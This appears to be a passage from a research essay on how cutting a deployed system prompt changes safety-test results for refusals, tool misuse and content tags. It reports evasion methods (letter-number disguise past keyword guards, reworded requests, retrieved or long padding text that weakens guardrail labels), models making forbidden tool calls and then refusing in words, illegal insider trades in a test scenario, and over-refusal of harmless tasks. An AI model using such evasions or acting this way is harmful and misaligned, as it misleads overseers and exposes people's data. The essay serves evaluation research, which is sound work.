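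Later versions of the wrapper added helpfulness clauses only when the keyword patterns found no sign of harm. These clauses told the model that nothing suspicious had been found and that it should complete the task. The researchers then disguised harmful requests by replacing letters with similar-looking numbers, so the patterns missed them. Claude Haiku 5.5 completed none of the disguised harmful tool tasks without the wrapper and 16% with it. For MAI Code 1.1 Flash, the rate rose from 12% to 28%. Rewording the clause so it no longer implied the request was safe lowered the rates to 0% and 8%.

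Removing the clauses also raised refusals of harmless tool tasks by 4 to 28 percentage points on all four models tested, while the overall unsafe rate did not change significantly. Each rate is based on 25 tasks, so a single task changes it by four points, but the direction was the same for every model. A shortened prompt that keeps the guardrails and drops the helpfulness text will therefore probably produce more over-refusal in the test than in the product.

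Lantern's instruction never to lecture the user could work the same way, so a tester who cuts it because it seems to affect only tone may overstate how often Lantern refuses.

### Tool-use instructions

Tool descriptions and tool rules make up most of a typical deployed prompt, so they are the most tempting part to delete. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested how instructions about tools affect what a model does when someone asks it to misuse the tools. They set up six models as assistants in medicine, finance, education, human resources, law and computer infrastructure. Each model had simulated tools and received requests for restricted data. Most requests included a jailbreak, a message written to get around the model's safeguards.

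Each assistant's base prompt stayed the same in all conditions. The neutral condition added no suffix and had only an ordinary line about using the available tools. The safety condition added a suffix telling the model to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool, and to explain itself instead of proceeding if a request seemed to break privacy rules. A different suffix encouraged the model to call tools first and use all of them. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model made no forbidden tool call, followed by the percentage in which it called no tools.

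| Model | No forbidden call: neutral | Safety suffix | Tool suffix | No call at all: neutral | Safety suffix | Tool suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 74 | 93 | 66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 22 | 67 | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 21 | 49 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 7 | 23 | 35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 19 | 58 | 10 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 14 | 53 | 5 |

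The safety suffix is only three sentences long, yet it raised GPT-5.2's safe rate by 42 points. Naik and colleagues found a near-zero change for GPT-5.2 Pro, a related model. The two results are compatible because Naik and colleagues scored mostly ordinary tasks, while Cartagena and Teixeira scored attempts to extract restricted data. Safety text can sharply change a strong model's behavior when the test contains requests that the model does not already refuse.

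Most of the improvement came from models calling no tools. GPT-5.2's safe rate rose by 42 percentage points under the safety suffix, and the share of runs in which it called no tool rose by 45. Among runs with at least one tool call, it avoided forbidden calls 11% of the time under the neutral prompt and 15% under the safety suffix. This resembles Gupta and Tanwisuth's result for text, in that the instruction mainly reduced how often the model acted and did much less to improve its choice between permitted and forbidden actions.

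The suffix encouraging tool use made five of the six models less safe. DeepSeek V3.2's safe rate instead rose from 21% to 50%, because it made fewer tool calls with the suffix. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain why. The size of the safety suffix's effect also varied by subject. GPT-5.2's safe rate rose by 59 points in finance but by only 21 in law, so a test in one field would be a misleading guide to the suffix's effect in another.

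The experiment also compared the models' written responses with their tool calls. Under the tool suffix, GPT-5.2 ended 266 of roughly 756 runs with a refusal that revealed no personal data, but in 211 of those runs it had already made a forbidden tool call. In some of these runs, the model may have looked up the data before switching to a refusal, but the lookup had still happened. Both a refusal and a forbidden call occurred in 21% of GPT-5.2's runs under the neutral prompt, 7% under the safety suffix and 28% under the tool suffix.

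Cartagena and Teixeira report text refusals mainly in combination with tool calls, so their results don't show how much each suffix changed text refusals overall. They do show why a tester cannot use text refusals as a substitute for measuring tool calls. If a shortened prompt leaves out the tools, the model can only refuse or comply in words, and a refusal counts as safe even when the same model in the product would make the forbidden call and then refuse.

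### Limits on subject matter

A rule that confines an assistant to one job looks less like a safety rule than the others, so a tester may cut it as product description. *OffTopicEval* tested such rules with 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each system prompt set out the assistant's role, what it should and should not do, how to resist manipulation, and how to answer requests outside its scope. The off-topic requests were multiple-choice exam questions, either asked directly or rewritten to look like part of the assistant's job.

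In the experiment that built the system prompt up from one paragraph to eight, Llama 3.3 70B's refusal rate on direct off-topic questions rose most when the fifth paragraph was added, from 32.6% to 73.5%. The rate with six paragraphs is 74.6% in the paper's text but 84.6% in its table. If the table is right, the six-paragraph rate is 14 points above the full prompt's 70.7% and outside the five-point margin, which the figure in the text would meet.

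By either figure, the last two paragraphs lowered the refusal rate. A shortened prompt can therefore be stricter than the full one, even when the removed text came from the same set of rules.

Scope rules also differ from general safety priorities in their effect on discriminability (d'). As the prompt for Qwen-3 30B grew from one paragraph to eight, its refusals of direct off-topic questions rose from 29.8% to 82.3%, while its refusals of questions within its job rose only from 23.0% to 28.8%. If we treat the off-topic questions as the ones to refuse, d' rose from about 0.2 to 1.5. This is probably because a model learns to recognize dangerous requests in training, but only the prompt specifies that a medical scheduler should turn away algebra questions, so the model has little basis for deciding when that information is deleted.

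Disguised questions were much harder. With the whole prompt, Llama 3.3 70B refused only about 4% of them. Mistral 24B refused 6.8% with one paragraph and 76.6% with eight, but the share of questions within its scope that it accepted fell from 90.6% to 71.7%. The best closed models did better with the full scope prompt. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused at least 95% of both direct and disguised questions, and GPT-5 refused 98.4% of direct questions and 63.4% of disguised ones. The paragraph-by-paragraph experiment covered only open models, so it doesn't show how much these three depended on the details of the prompt.

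Repeating an instruction can also change how often a model refuses. In another experiment, a reminder after the user's question told the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. With the reminder, Llama 3.3 70B refused 85.4% of disguised questions, up from 4.2%, and still accepted 98.3% of questions within its scope. Gemma-3 27B refused 69.3% of disguised questions, up from 18.2%, but accepted only 37.1% of questions within its scope, down from 73.7%.

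An alternative reminder instructed the model to restate the question in its simplest form before answering. Either reminder raised GPT-5's refusals of disguised questions by about 10 points. One of them cut Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance of legitimate questions from 96.7% to 56.6%.

These reminders contained no new rule. For some of these models, removing a sentence that only repeats or points back to an earlier instruction would have been among the most damaging cuts, even though it looks like the safest. However, the reminders came after the user's message, so a repetition inside the system prompt may have a weaker effect.

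### Which deletions are risky for which models

The table below lists the expected effect of each deletion. The entries for helpfulness clauses come from tests in which Khan and colleagues removed those clauses. The other entries are inferences from experiments that added or swapped instructions, and they assume that the rest of a long prompt does not cancel the effect.

| Deleted text | Expected change | Models most at risk |
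|---|---|---|
| General safety priorities | Fewer refusals of harmful and harmless requests | Models that often comply with harmful requests when they have no system prompt |
| Conditions and fallbacks | Slightly fewer refusals of both kinds, but more over-refusal if an exception is lost | Most models |
| Helpfulness clauses | More refusals of harmless requests, and sometimes of harmful ones | Models that already over-refuse agent tasks, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 |
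| Encouragement to use tools | Fewer forbidden tool calls | GPT-5.2 and others that call tools readily; the reverse for DeepSeek V3.2 |
| Limits on subject matter | Far fewer refusals of off-topic requests | Open models such as Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen-3 30B |

Extracting the safety clauses keeps the text in the first row but usually removes the helpfulness clauses and the encouragement to use tools. Removing either should make most models more cautious, so the model will probably refuse more in the test than in the product. The test would then overstate both the model's protection against harmful requests and its over-refusal.

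The opposite error is likely if the extraction misses a limit on subject matter because the limit appears in the description of the assistant's role. The model might then refuse requests about weapons and drugs as the product does, since those refusals come mostly from its training, but answer nearly everything else.

A model's general strength is not enough to predict how deleting a safety instruction will affect its refusals. GPT-5.3-Codex rarely complied with direct harmful requests, with or without extra safety text, but it completed harmful tool tasks when most of that text was removed. A better guide is how often the model refuses the kind of request being tested when the instruction is absent. The deletion probably matters little if the model nearly always refuses such requests, but it may change many of the results if the model refuses only some of the time.

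Even then, a tester cannot assume that the same cut will shift results in the same direction for different models. Cutting an instruction to use tools freely would probably make GPT-5.2 look safer than it is in the product and DeepSeek V3.2 look more dangerous.

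## The effects of prompt length and wording

Cutting instructions from a prompt makes it shorter, and summarising what remains changes the wording. If the model then refuses more often, the cause could be the missing instructions, the shorter length or the new wording. Comparing only the full and shortened prompts measures the combined effect of these changes, so the tester can't tell whether to restore an instruction, test at the original length or go back to the original wording.

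*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) shows that comparing long and short inputs can be misleading when the shortening removes information the model needs. The experiment cut long test inputs to a quarter of their length, either by removing the middle regardless of its content or by removing only text irrelevant to the question. On BABILong, a test that hides simple facts in the text of books, GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.92 to 0.31 when the middle was removed, but rose from 0.93 to 0.95 when only irrelevant text was removed. The score fell in the first case because the cut removed facts needed to answer the questions, but that result alone could be mistaken for an effect of length. The experiment measured question answering, but the same problem arises in measuring refusals when instructions are deleted from a system prompt.

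### Controls for length and wording

A tester can measure the effect of length by adding neutral filler to the shortened prompt until it is as long as the full one. Neutral filler is text that contains no instructions and is unrelated to the requests, such as a passage on the geology of Iceland. The filler should go where the deleted text was, so that the remaining rules keep their original positions.

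To measure the effect of wording, the tester can rewrite the rules several times at about the same length, keeping every condition and exception. Here are some invented results:

| Prompt | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | 82% |
| Shortened prompt | 90% |
| Shortened prompt with filler, as long as the full prompt | 88% |
| Four same-length rewordings of the shortened prompt | 87% to 92% |

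Adding filler narrows the eight-point gap by two points, which is roughly the effect of length. If the tester copied the rules word for word, the other six points come from the missing instructions. If the tester summarised the rules, those six points also include the effect of the new wording, which could account for most of them, since rewording alone produces a spread of five points. This calculation assumes that length has the same effect whether or not the deleted instructions are present.

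The choice of filler can affect a model's accuracy. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) reports that the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 59.1% of a set of exam questions correctly with no filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, and only 36.0% with the same amount of blank space.

Some researchers instead mask the filler, which hides it from the model but leaves the rest of the text in its original position. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) used both blank space and masking, and concluded that length by itself makes models worse. Liu reproduced the losses from masking on exam questions. But when the task was to find a number in a long text, masking 32,000 tokens of filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. Liu attributes this drop to the gaps that masking creates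 between positions, which models never encounter in training.

Visible prose is therefore the better filler. Liu did not try it on exam questions beyond about 4,000 tokens, so length alone may still hurt reasoning. A tester should also use at least two unrelated passages, because if they give different refusal rates, at least one of them isn't neutral.

### The Aithos experiment

In *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, Libert and Henselmans describe an experiment they ran for the Aithos Foundation, which studies how reliably AI systems make decisions. They compared many versions of one safety test, a scenario that other researchers released in November 2023. In it, the model acts as a trading agent for a company in trouble, receives an illegal tip about a merger and has to decide whether to trade on it.

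The team wrote 200 variants of the scenario: 50 much shorter than the original, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. They ran each variant 100 times on eight models and counted the runs in which the model made the illegal trade.

| Model | Much shorter variants | Original wording | Much longer variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 | about 0% | about 31% | very low |
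| Llama 3.3 | near 0% | over 85% | high, but varied widely |
| Llama 2 | lower | similar to other prompts of that length | higher |
| Claude Haiku 3, Mistral, Mistral 3, Qwen 2 | lower | at or near the peak | lower |

Llama 3.3 broke the law in most runs with the original prompt, but a tester who used a much shorter version would have found it almost perfectly safe. For Claude Sonnet 4, any version would have led to the same conclusion.

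The experiment does not show that length caused these differences. A much shorter scenario leaves out details of the original and may put less pressure on the model to save the company. In earlier tests by the scenario's creators, such pressure affected how often models made the trade. The variants close to the original length are a better test of wording. Qwen 3 made the trade about as often on these as on the original, so the exact wording seems to matter little for that model. Llama 3.3 made the trade less often on average than on the original, and its rate varied widely among the variants.

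Aithos suggests that Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 learned the problem from the published scenario. Their training data is more recent than the scenario, and training on it may have created a weakness specific to its wording. This could explain why Llama 3.3 did worst on the original wording, but the experiment did not test this explanation directly.

Other results make the explanation doubtful. Claude Haiku 3's training data should predate the scenario, yet the model also made the trade most often on prompts close to the original. Aithos suggests that the original happens to combine a length, structure and framing that encourage violations. If so, that combination could also explain the newer models' results, even if they had no exposure to the scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 is newer than Llama 3.3 and never made the trade, which suggests that exposure is not enough on its own, although Anthropic may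 have kept the scenario out of its training data because the researchers had marked it for exclusion.

There is also a selection effect, because researchers tend to publish scenarios that produce the behaviour they want to study. GPT-4 often traded illegally in this one. Most rewordings of such a scenario would probably produce fewer violations, even if the original had never appeared in any model's training data.

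In an earlier Aithos study, *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) ran 36 rewordings of the same scenario 300 times each on seven models. When they changed only the company's name, Llama 3.3 made the trade in 43.0% of runs for "Meridian Partners", 77.3% for the original "WhiteStone Inc" and 88.3% for "Phoenix Asset Management". Familiarity with the published text does not easily explain why one new name increased the violations, but the model could still have recognised the scenario because the rest of it was unchanged.

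Training two copies of a model, one with the scenario and one without, would show whether exposure to the scenario explains the fall in violations after rewording. An easier test would be to write a new scenario, choose the wording that produces the most violations and then reword it. If violations fell in the same way, there would be little need to explain the original fall by exposure.

### Rewording rules and requests

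Wording can also change whether a model follows an instruction. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) tested coding-agent policies written in several styles. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, complied 78.0% of the time when the policy was a direct instruction, 77.2% when the instruction came with a reason, and 64.2% when the policy was phrased conditionally. A summary that turned a direct rule into a conditional one could therefore reduce compliance considerably. These were coding policies, so the effect on refusals could be larger or smaller.

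In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models harmless requests related to crime, with and without an opening statement that the user was a defence lawyer or worked for a national supreme court. Three of the four refused significantly more often with the statement. In a further test on paragraphs from Swiss court judgments, Llama 3.1 8B refused 18.8% of the English texts without the supreme-court statement and 69.0% with it. As a control, the researchers reworded the statements and found no significant effect on the results, which suggests that the models were reacting to the claim of legal authority and not to particular words.

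The wording of the user's request also matters. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, reworded each of 66 harmful requests that GPT-4.1 had refused and 65 that GPT-4o had refused 25 times. The models still refused about 95% of the reworded versions. But for 32% of the requests to GPT-4.1 and 28% of those to GPT-4o, the model provided some or all of the harmful content in response to at least one reworded version.

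These flips were concentrated in a minority of requests. With an equal 5% chance of flipping on each attempt, about 70% of requests would have flipped at least once in 25 attempts. The type of content mattered more than the style of rewording. Requests for malware code never flipped, while requests for one kind of threatening text flipped 16% of the time on GPT-4o and 24% on GPT-4.1.

Some of Heverin's versions changed how much detail the request asked for, so they were not pure paraphrases. The study also did not compare the flips with repeated runs of the unchanged requests, so some flips may be ordinary variation between runs. Because the model had refused every original request, the experiment could detect lost refusals but not new ones.

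### Refusals in long contexts

Several studies have measured how refusals change as the amount of harmless text grows. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark with simulated tools such as web search and social media. They placed up to 200,000 tokens of random text, fiction, encyclopedia articles or other task descriptions before or after the task.

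With random text added after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's summary, but to half the starting rate according to its results section. GPT-5's rate stayed high. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate dipped slightly, then jumped as the text approached the limit of the model's context window.

Part of this may have little to do with safety. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast scored zero even on harmless tasks, and GPT-4.1-nano's score on them fell from 80% to 40%. Hadeliya and colleagues acknowledge that a model may refuse for other reasons when it can no longer do the task. The type of padding also mattered, as GPT-4.1-nano completed more of the harmful tasks with fiction than with random tokens.

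Most system prompts are also far shorter than 200,000 tokens. They averaged roughly 7,500 tokens in the products that Lin and colleagues audited. Grok 4 Fast's refusals began to decline after 5,000 tokens, but only gradually. The paper gives two starting points for the increase in GPT-4.1-nano's refusals, 10,000 tokens in one passage and 50,000 in another.

On most models, prompt length seems to matter less when a request is openly harmful. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average share of safe responses across 15 models was 100% with no added text, 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000, although Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55%.

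None of these experiments isolates the effect of system prompt length, because they added text outside the system prompt. The closest test of an instruction file is *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026). The file told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to begin every function it wrote with a fixed comment, and the study measured whether the comment appeared rather than whether the model refused requests. McMillan kept this rule at the top and lengthened the file from 25 lines to 500 by adding ordinary project guidance below it.

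| Length of file | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| 25 lines | 60.0% |
| 100 lines | 65.2% |
| 250 lines | 67.7% |
| 500 lines | 64.0% |

The differences were not statistically significant, and there was no steady decline with length. But the experiment had only a 70% chance of detecting a ten-point effect, so it cannot establish that the lengths are equivalent to within five points. The result also applies only to a simple rule that covers every function. A refusal rule requires the model to judge whether a request is harmful. To learn how length affects that judgement, a tester still has to run the filler control on the product's own prompt.

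## Content tags and the instructions that compete with them

The fixed comment in McMillan's experiment is much like a content tag, since the model must print exact text in an exact place. Ordinary project guidance had no clear effect on it. But a deployed prompt also contains rules about the form of the answer, which can interfere with a tag in ways that project guidance does not.

### Two ways to tag and four possible results

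In self-tagging, the model that writes the answer also labels it, following an instruction in its system prompt. Lantern, for example, puts CONTENT: VIOLENCE above the title of a violent story. Other products use a second model, which labels the user's request or the finished answer according to its own written policy.

When a model tags its own answers, shortening the system prompt changes the instructions that appear alongside the tagging instruction. If a second model labels the answers instead, its policy stays the same, but the labels can still change if the shortened prompt leads to different answers.

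Lantern's tag can turn out in four ways:

| Result | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct tag | A graphically violent story has CONTENT: VIOLENCE above its title |
| Missed tag | A graphically violent story has no tag |
| False tag | A story about a picnic has the tag |
| Malformed tag | A graphically violent story opens with "Warning: some violence", which the app's software does not recognise |

The missed-tag rate is the share of violent stories that lack the tag, and the false-tag rate is the share of other stories that have it, so a test with only violent requests gives almost no data on false tags. Malformed tags need a separate count because, although the app's software treats them as missed tags, a reader would still get the warning, and a developer could fix many of them by making the software less strict.

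### Why shortening may affect tags more than refusals

Lantern's refusals of weapon requests probably come mostly from the model's training, but it produces its tag only because of an instruction in the prompt. To produce the tag, the model has to apply Lantern's rule, recognise that its own story is graphically violent, and put the tag in the right place.

The model also has to follow the other output rules in the same reply, including the title and no-label rules that conflict with the tag. A tester who keeps only the safety rules deletes the title and no-label rules but keeps the tagging rule. The model should then add the tag more often in the test than in the product, while refusals that come from training should change less.

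This hypothesis may be wrong. A tagging rule is short and precise, so a capable model might follow it whatever else the prompt contains. Some refusals also depend entirely on the prompt, such as a medical scheduler's refusal to do algebra. A direct test would restore the deleted output rules one at a time and measure tags and refusals after each step. The experiments below test parts of the argument, mostly how far other rules and tasks reduce compliance with an output rule, but none of them compares tags with refusals.

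### Following many rules at once

*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) gives the simplest evidence of competition, from a test of Python programming. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a line-length limit 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, and 20% of the time when the prompt contained five others. Claude 3.5 fell from 97% to 2%. Some of the drop may come from real conflict between the rules, since indentation also affects line length. These are old models, but the result shows how misleading it can be to test a format rule alone.

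The Monkey Island stress test, the adventure-game test by Mu and colleagues, is closer to tagging because its rules require particular text under particular conditions and do not contradict one another. The researchers ran five models 100 times at each number of rules from 1 to 20, and a model passed a run only if it responded correctly to every rule's trigger. Pass rates fell towards zero for all five as the number of rules grew, although o3-mini, a reasoning model, did better than the rest.

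Part of that fall occurs because a model must obey every rule to pass. If it obeys each rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, it passes a one-rule test 90% of the time but a 20-rule test only 12% of the time (0.9^20). A run with 20 rules also takes at least 20 turns, so the conversation grows with the list of rules. The test therefore shows that a model will probably break some rule in a crowded prompt, but not how much the crowding raises its chance of missing one particular tag.

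Newer models can follow more rules at once. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay under 10 to 160 rules, such as a required first word, an exact closing sentence, and words to include or avoid. A program checked every rule. The table gives the share of essays that followed all of them.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
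| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

In early 2025, models failed nearly every run with 20 rules. By mid-2026, Sonnet 5 followed all 20 in three quarters of its essays. The comparison is loose, because Eliav's rules all apply to one essay and none depends on a trigger later in a conversation. At least for these models, the limit is higher than it was but still exists.

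The table can also be used to estimate roughly how often Sonnet 5 followed each rule. If rules fail independently, its 93.8% with 10 rules means that it followed each one about 99.4% of the time. At that rate, 77% of its 40-rule essays would have had no mistakes. The actual figure was 23.8%, which corresponds to about 96.5% per rule. Adding 30 rules therefore lowered the per-rule rate by about three percentage points, much less than the 70-point drop in essays without mistakes. The true loss may be larger, because the added rules were mostly easy ones about single words, which should have raised the average.

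A three-point loss on one tag could fall within a tester's margin, but it could also be serious, because the share of missed tags would rise nearly sixfold, from 0.6% to 3.5%.

A similar calculation explains why estimates of how many rules a model can handle differ so much. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) had GPT-4o mini replace words in meaningless text, with one rule for each word. The model could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. It also scored close to zero in the Monkey Island test, with far fewer rules. Word replacement is an easier task, but the two tests are also scored differently. At 95% per rule, a model would get all of 20 rules right only 36% of the time. A tester who cares about one tag should look at that tag's success rate, not the share of answers that satisfy every rule.

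Kutomanov also reviews earlier experiments, including one that gave models up to 500 instructions to include particular words in a report. With that many instructions, most errors were omissions. If models handle tags the same way, prompts with many instructions should mainly lead to missing tags, which are harder to notice than malformed ones.

The position and layout of the rules can also affect compliance. When Eliav moved 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message, Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with individual rules rose by 6.6 points and Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell by 8.7. Rewriting 80 rules from plain lines into prose lowered Gemini's compliance by 10.7 points and changed the other four models' compliance by about one point or less. A tester who summarises a list of output rules as a paragraph, or pastes the tagging rule into the user's message, may therefore change the tag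 rate without removing any rule.

### Extra work and rules that apply late

Other tasks can compete with a tag even when they come with no output rules. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, added a second task, such as a school maths problem, to 90 prompts that each combined a request with one formatting rule. The share of answers that followed the rule fell by 1 to 20 percentage points, depending on the added task.

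How much compliance fell depended heavily on the kind of rule. With one maths problem added, compliance with a rule to end on an exact phrase fell by 50 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and by 17 points for both o4-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. Compliance with bans on particular words did not fall for any of the three. Mittal suggests that a ban applies to every word the model writes, whereas a closing phrase depends on an instruction the model has to retain throughout the answer.

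This fits the hypothesis, because a tag is something the model must remember to add. But a model could fail the closing-phrase check without having forgotten the rule. Given a writing task and then a maths problem, it might put the phrase at the end of the first task and go on to the second. There were also only six prompts for each kind of rule, so the exact sizes of the drops mean little.

Mittal also tried putting the formatting rule under a prominent heading and repeating at the end that the model should follow it. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100%. Some of the improvement may have come from leaving out the original writing task, which gave the model less to do. Still, a tester who deletes a closing reminder about tags as redundant could lower the tag rate.

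Lantern's full prompt includes an instruction to save every finished story with a tool, and the shortened prompt omits this instruction. If extra work makes models omit tags, this is another reason to expect more missing tags in the product than in tests with the shortened prompt. The risk is probably greater for products that put the tag at the end of an answer than for Lantern, which puts it first.

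### General rules and exact formats

Removing text can also lower the tag rate, though so far it has seemed likely to raise it. Commey (2026) found this with two small open models in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*. In one task, the model had to extract information and return only JSON, a data format that software can read. In another, it had to answer questions from supplied text and include citation markers. Each task had 30 cases.

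Commey compared a minimal prompt with several longer ones. One added generic rules to the user's message, one used a fuller system prompt meant as an improvement, and one added general guidance that told the model to preserve the required format. The table shows how many of the 30 cases passed every check.

| Model and task | Minimal prompt | Generic rules | Fuller system prompt | Guidance that preserves the format |
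|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, JSON only | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, JSON only | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Llama 3 8B, citations | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, citations | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |

Suppose a product used the fuller system prompt and a tester cut it down to the minimal one. Llama's JSON results would fall from 28 passes to none, mostly because the model wraps the data in explanations or formatting marks, which counts as malformed in the terms used for tags. Qwen's citation results would rise from 16 passes to 26. The cut would therefore make Llama's JSON output look much worse than it is in the product, and Qwen's citations look better.

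Citation markers are the closer match to content tags, but the citation check also required particular words from the source, so some of Qwen's failures may have had correct markers and lacked only those words. The models are old and small, and Commey wrote both the prompts and the tests and ran each case once. Still, the drop from 26 to 9 is too large to be due to chance.

These results support only part of the hypothesis. A tag's rate can depend heavily on the instructions around it, but deleting those instructions does not always raise the rate. Instructions that compete with the tag, like Lantern's ban on labels, lower the rate, while instructions that stress exact output may raise it. A tester who deletes both kinds can't predict whether the measured rate will be too high or too low.

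The contrast with refusals is also too broad. It is plausible for refusals that come from training, but off-topic refusals depend on the prompt, and in *OffTopicEval* they fell by 52 points for one model, as large a change as most of those found for output formats. It is probably better to distinguish trained behaviour from prompted behaviour, which includes self-applied tags.

### Labels from a second model

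A tester who uses a second model to do the labelling might shorten that model's policy as well. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large a simple and a detailed policy for spotting requests that break the rules. The simple policy names ten categories of violation, such as violent crimes and self-harm, with at most a few words on each. The detailed policy defines the categories and gives more examples.

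The researchers scored the labels with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses violations or reports false ones. They tested four models on five sets of attacks, and the detailed policy scored higher in all 20 comparisons. On five sets of harmless requests, it scored lower in 18 of 20 comparisons, though only one drop reached 0.02.

The exception was Mistral Large, whose F1 score fell from 0.951 under the simple policy to 0.882 under the detailed one on a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. If every request in that set really is harmless, the model wrongly flagged about 9% under the simple policy and 21% under the detailed one, a larger difference than the F1 scores suggest.

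Cutting a detailed policy down to its category names would therefore probably produce more missed labels and fewer false ones. Deleting a general safety priority from a chat model's prompt has a similar effect on refusals. The detailed policy also asked for a confidence score and a category, so the extra definitions may not explain the whole difference. Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, which sells a rival guardrail, but that gives them little reason to favour one policy prompt over the other.

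A labelling model can also change its decision when the policy stays the same but other text is added to the request. Many products look up documents related to a question and add them to the model's input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how five models labelled 6,795 harmful requests, both alone and with five harmless Wikipedia passages attached.

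The passages flipped 10.9% of the labels on average, ranging from 3% to 24% across models. Of these flips, 72% turned a correct label into a wrong one. When the models labelled answers instead of requests, 8.4% of the labels flipped, and 64% of a hand-checked sample of 150 flips made the label worse. One passage caused a substantial number of flips, and adding more had little further effect.

About 14% of the labels on harmless requests flipped, but here two thirds of the flips were corrections. The passages seem to push the models towards the label "safe", so the models miss more harmful requests and wrongly flag fewer harmless ones. Telling the models to ignore the passages reduced the flips only slightly. If a product sends retrieved documents to its labelling model and the tester leaves them out, the test will probably undercount the harmful requests the product misses.

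The length of the labelled text also matters. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed harmful passages inside harmless encyclopedia text and varied the total length from about 250 words to about 32,000. They tested 15 guardrail configurations, counting the strict and loose settings of some models separately. On average, the share of harmful texts that the configurations caught fell by 50 percentage points from the shortest to the longest input, while the share of harmless texts that they labelled correctly fell by only 1.3 points.

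To test whether length alone caused the drop, the researchers filled the whole text with copies of the harmful passage. The detection rate fell by 18 points instead of 51, so most of the loss came from diluting the harmful passage with harmless text.

Some models start to miss more harmful texts well below 32,000 words, a length few chatbot answers reach. Llama Guard 3 caught 66% of harmful texts at 250 words but only 38% at 1,000, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B fell only from 84% to 82%. If Lantern's full prompt led to 1,000-word stories and the shortened prompt to 250-word ones, a labelling model like Llama Guard 3 could miss many more violent scenes in the product than in the test, even if the scenes were the same.

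Very long inputs also produced malformed labels. At 32,000 words, software could not read 39.7% of WildGuard's labels or 36.0% of NemotronGuard V3's, but it could read almost all the labels from most of the other models. Chen and colleagues counted unreadable labels as wrong. In a real product, the effect of an unreadable label would depend on whether the software blocks or allows text without a readable one.

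### Scoring refusals and tags together

Even with perfect labels, a tag rate can be misleading because a model tags only the answers it gives. Suppose a tester sends Lantern 100 requests for graphically violent stories, and every story the model writes needs the tag.

| | Full prompt | Shortened prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 40 | 60 |
| Answered with a correct tag | 45 | 36 |
| Answered without a tag | 15 | 4 |
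| Tag rate among answers | 75% | 90% |

The tagging rate was 90% on 40 requests with the shortened prompt and 75% on 60 requests with the full prompt. The two sets of requests may differ in difficulty, so the shortened prompt may not explain the 15-point difference.

Suppose, for example, that the model refuses 40 requests under both prompts, refuses another 20 only under the shortened prompt, and answers 40 under both. Under the full prompt, it tags its answers to 36 of the 40 requests it answers under both, and to 9 of the other 20. If it also tags 36 of those 40 under the shortened prompt, the tag rate on them is 90% under both prompts, and the whole gap in overall tag rates comes from refusals.

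The totals are also consistent with very different explanations. Under the full prompt, the model might have tagged all 20 extra requests but only 25 of the 40 shared ones, or 62.5%. The real difference in tagging would then be 27.5 points, almost twice the difference in the table. Or it might have tagged all 40 shared requests and only 5 of the extra ones, in which case the full prompt was better for tagging. We would need results for each request to distinguish these cases.

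Refusals distorted a measured rate in the same way in another of Eliav's experiments. Claude Sonnet 5 was asked 60 questions about a document of roughly 500,000 tokens. It got 86.7% right when the document was plain text, but 66.7% when it used markdown, a simple system of headings and bold text. Much of the apparent loss of accuracy came from the model declining to answer more often. In three quarters of the 20 failures with markdown, it said it had insufficient information. It got about 89% right of the 45 or so questions that it did answer.

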